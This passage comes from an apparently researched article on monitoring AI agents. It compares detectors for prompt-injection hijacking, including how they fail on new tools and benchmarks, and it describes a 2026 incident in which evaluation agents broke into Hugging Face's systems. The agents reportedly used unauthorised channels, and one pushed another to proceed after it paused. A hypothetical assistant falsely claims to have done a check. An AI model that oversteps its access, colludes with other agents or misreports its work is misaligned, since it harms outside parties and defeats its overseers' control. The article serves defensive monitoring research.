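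A stricter threshold would raise precision, but the detector would miss more attacks. Averaged over all thresholds, precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.23 for the combined detector and 0.38 for the sequence model. For half of the alarms to be correct while the detector still flags 77% of hijacked sessions, the false-positive rate can be at most 1.6% at a 2% attack rate and 0.08% at a 0.1% attack rate. Zavrak cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that far exceeds both limits, with a false-positive rate of 66.7% on benign data.

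Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the agent produces. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that resemble attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.117 when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 when they all resemble attacks. Precision would probably be closer to 0.039 for an assistant that often sends files to outside addresses for good reasons.

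### When the agent has new tools

Giving an agent new tools also changes the data that the detector receives. To simulate this, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test sessions, so that the detectors treated them as unknown.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
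| Ten general measurements | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence model with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5% to 7% | 5% to 7% |

The sequence model went from the best of the first three detectors to the worst when every tool name was hidden. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would then be below 0.03 even if it flagged every hijacked session. The ranking changed well before all the names were hidden. When 48% of the calls still used known tools, the combined detector was no better than the ten general measurements alone.

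The problem arises in training, where the sequence model learns a list of 32 numbers to represent each tool. It also has a list for unknown tools, but the training sessions contain none, so it never learns to use that list. In a related test, the model scored sessions from a domain absent from training. For a typical harmless session from that domain, the model's tool inputs alone multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about 680, compared with harmless training sessions.

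Dropout is a simple repair that replaces each tool name with the unknown label 20% of the time during training, so the model learns to work without some names. This kept the false-positive rate low and didn't worsen performance when all the tools were known. But dropout can't restore the missing information, and with no known tools, the repaired model still ranked sessions less well than the ten measurements did.

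The domain test was harder because the subject of the work changed along with the tools. The sequence model's AUROC fell to between 0.639 and 0.736. The embedding detector did much better, at 0.904 to 0.959, because an encoder can embed an unfamiliar tool name. But its threshold no longer worked. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web domains, and it found only 34.5% of the hijacked sessions in banking and 62.0% in email.

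Abbasi and colleagues tried to correct the thresholds without labels, using 200 sessions from the new domain to restore the original alert rate. The combined detector's false-positive rate was still between 21.7% and 31.2% on average. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence model then found only 12% to 27% of the hijacked sessions. This method can limit the number of alarms, but it doesn't make the detector better at ranking sessions.

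### When the sessions come from another benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues next applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo. For comparison, they also trained the same kinds of detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on tasks that were not in the training data.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten general measurements | 0.482 | 0.741 |
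| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors was distinguishable from chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

Unseen tools only partly explain the detectors' failure on AgentDojo. Just 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls use a tool that occurs in the harmless AgentDrift training sessions, but the embedding and text detectors, which don't depend on known tool names, failed too. They had apparently learned how AgentDrift's sessions were written. The two benchmarks also define hijacking differently and contain different attacks, and the study can't separate these causes.

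The high scores within AgentDojo should also be read with caution. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones, and searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of sessions where the agent was attacked but did not carry out the attacker's goal, so the text detector mostly detects attempted attacks rather than hijacked agents.

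A language-model monitor transferred much better. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck leaves out what the tools returned, so the model never reads the planted text. Abbasi and colleagues ran it without training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

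| Monitor and benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

Even so, most alarms would be false in all four cases. The highest precision, 0.320, is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.591), and the same monitor had the lowest precision on the other benchmark. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the results there may be somewhat optimistic.

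The monitor distinguished attempted from successful attacks better than the text detector trained on AgentDojo did. It flagged 6.3% of the unsuccessful attacks with Claude and 21.2% with Llama, while the text detector flagged 30.8%. This may be because the monitor compares each action with the user's request, which a baseline of tool calls doesn't include, but the study doesn't prove that this is why the monitor transferred.

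### What carries over to a baseline of harmless sessions

All five trained detectors learned from thousands of labelled attacks, so their AUROCs are little direct evidence of how well a Markov baseline or an outlier score would work. With the same data, such a method would probably do worse on attacks like those in the training set, but it could do better on a new kind of attack because it doesn't rely on examples of old ones.

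For any method that scores single sessions, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) depends on how common attacks are. With a false-positive rate of 1% and an attack rate of 2%, such a method has to catch about half of the hijacked sessions for half of its alarms to be correct. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision can't exceed 0.09 even if it catches every hijacked session. The rates reported for Skynet and Trajectory Guard, which learned from harmless examples, imply precisions of about 0.67 and 0.27 at a 2% attack rate. Because Skynet's false-positive rate is based on five false alarms, its precision could range from roughly 0.46 to 0.86, and this range doesn't account for its harmless and anomalous sessions coming from different sources.

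Two-sample tests are less suited to rare attacks. By the 1/r² rule, detecting hijackings in 2% of sessions takes 2,500 times as many sessions as detecting an agent that is hijacked in every session.

New tools should affect baselines at least as badly. A rule that flags every new transition will flag every session that uses a new tool. Praetor blocked many normal tasks after a fifth of its tools changed. Grouping tools into action types reduces the damage, much as dropout does for the sequence model.

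The failed transfer between benchmarks matters less for a baseline, since the operator would normally record it from the agent being monitored. The failure is still a reason not to expect a published detection rate to hold for another agent. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate only from their own agent's sessions, and the detection rate only from realistic test attacks on that agent.

The study also roughly compares simple rates with the order of tool calls. Most of the ten general measurements are counts or averages that an operator could put on a dashboard. At a 2% attack rate, the detector using these measurements produced 17.5 false alarms for every correct one. Adding the order of the calls reduced the false alarms to 3.2 for every correct one, although the sequence model found fewer of the hijacked sessions. But both detectors used labelled attacks, so the result doesn't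 show that a test built only from harmless sessions would find more hijackings than an alarm on a well-chosen rate. Bhardwaj's comparison with pass rates doesn't show this either, because it identifies no deliberate change in the agents.

Behaviour adapted to a detector lowers the detector's value, and of the eleven studies in the audit, only Dang's evaluation of Praetor tested this.

### Misbehaviour that is already normal

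An agent can also misbehave without an outsider's instructions, by pursuing a goal nobody gave it or using means its operator would forbid. Researchers call this misalignment, and the baseline may already include such behavior.

Suppose that in 5% of its sessions, both in the baseline and now, the assistant skips the check and then claims to have done it. A two-sample test finds no difference between the two sets of sessions.

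An outlier score can find some of these sessions, but only a limited share. If the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of baseline sessions exceed it, about 20 of the next 2,000 sessions will raise an alarm. About 100 of the 2,000 contain the false claim. Even if the score ranks all 100 above every honest session, the operator receives only 20 of them. In general, if a share b of sessions misbehaves both in the baseline and now, and the threshold flags a share α of the baseline, then:

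share of misbehaving sessions found ≤ α/b

The more common the misbehaviour was in the baseline, the smaller the share of it the operator can find. Hijackings, by contrast, are hard to find because they are rare.

Misbehaviour can also consist entirely of ordinary steps. If the assistant leaves an embarrassing figure out of a sales summary, it still searches, reads, writes, checks and sends. The summary's embedding may be almost the same as a complete summary's. Someone would have to compare the summary with its sources to find the omission.

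In July 2026, for example, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software. Many of its tasks may be impossible, and the agents looked for the answers elsewhere.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces part of this behaviour to training. When a tool was missing or broken, agents sometimes probed the surrounding systems for another way to finish the task. Some succeeded and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. The rate of probing rose during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. A rolling baseline would have shifted along with a gradual rise, so a test against it could have missed the change. A baseline fixed at the start of training would have differed from later behaviour even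 without the probing, because training is supposed to change the model.

The same report describes agents in the training run that sometimes communicated with each other through channels OpenAI had not authorised. The overall rate of such communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this increase, so the case supports looking beyond a single rate. It isn't evidence that a statistical test would have worked, because OpenAI found the increase by having monitors review the models' written reasoning after the incident.

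The choice of baseline tasks also matters. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. A baseline recorded on solvable tasks might therefore contain very little of the behaviour, even if the model was already prone to it. A test would detect a difference when harder tasks arrived, but an operator could easily attribute it to the change in tasks.

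The distinction between hijacking and misalignment is also not always clear. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. No outside attacker was involved, but an agent that takes its goals from a message board closely resembles a hijacked one.

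### What detected the attack on Hugging Face

The agents' message board was inside Artifactory, a service through which OpenAI supplied them with software packages. Four alarms between late June and mid-July were related to the agents' activity.

| Date in 2026 | What raised the alarm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program probes for open network connections | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
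| 5 July | Artifactory was unavailable after sustained heavy use by agents | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 13 to 16 July | Hugging Face's anomaly-detection system flagged the intrusion | Hugging Face removed the intruder and disclosed the incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests related to identities and access | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the intrusion the next day |

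OpenAI describes its own three alarms without mentioning a statistical baseline of the agents' actions. A port sweep is a recognised warning sign in network security, and an outage is obvious to anyone who needs the service. The alarm of 19 July comes closest to a distribution-level test because it concerned "unusual" activity, but OpenAI does not explain what the tool compared that activity with.

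The clearest case of anomaly detection was by the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise in security data. Correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. The company does not give a false-positive rate or explain how the system defines an anomaly. The system also monitored Hugging Face's servers, not the agents' traces, which OpenAI held. Its success is therefore weak evidence about tests on tool calls, though it does suggest that combining signals can help.

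Hugging Face apparently detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The agents spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests its first response was slower than it wanted.

A rule that flags new events might have raised an alarm on 20 April, almost 12 weeks before the intrusion. That is the date of the first file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to Artifactory, which agents were supposed to use to obtain packages. But the alarm would have concerned a single file, probably among many other new events, because models in training often do new things. A baseline recorded in June would already have included the message board.

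Someone would also have had to recognise the importance of an earlier alarm. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, responders correctly identified the source of the port sweep but still advised that the evaluation could continue. In both cases, people noticed the behaviour before the intrusion but failed to work out what it meant.

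OpenAI has chosen to expand a different method, chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reads an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. This can reveal intentions that aren't visible in the agent's tool calls. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and using what it learned to improve its retrospective reviews' detection of this kind of behaviour.

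The report gives no false-positive rate for the monitoring. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Most alerts were false when Abbasi and colleagues tested monitors at a 2% attack rate. If the same is true at OpenAI, staff will be under constant pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.
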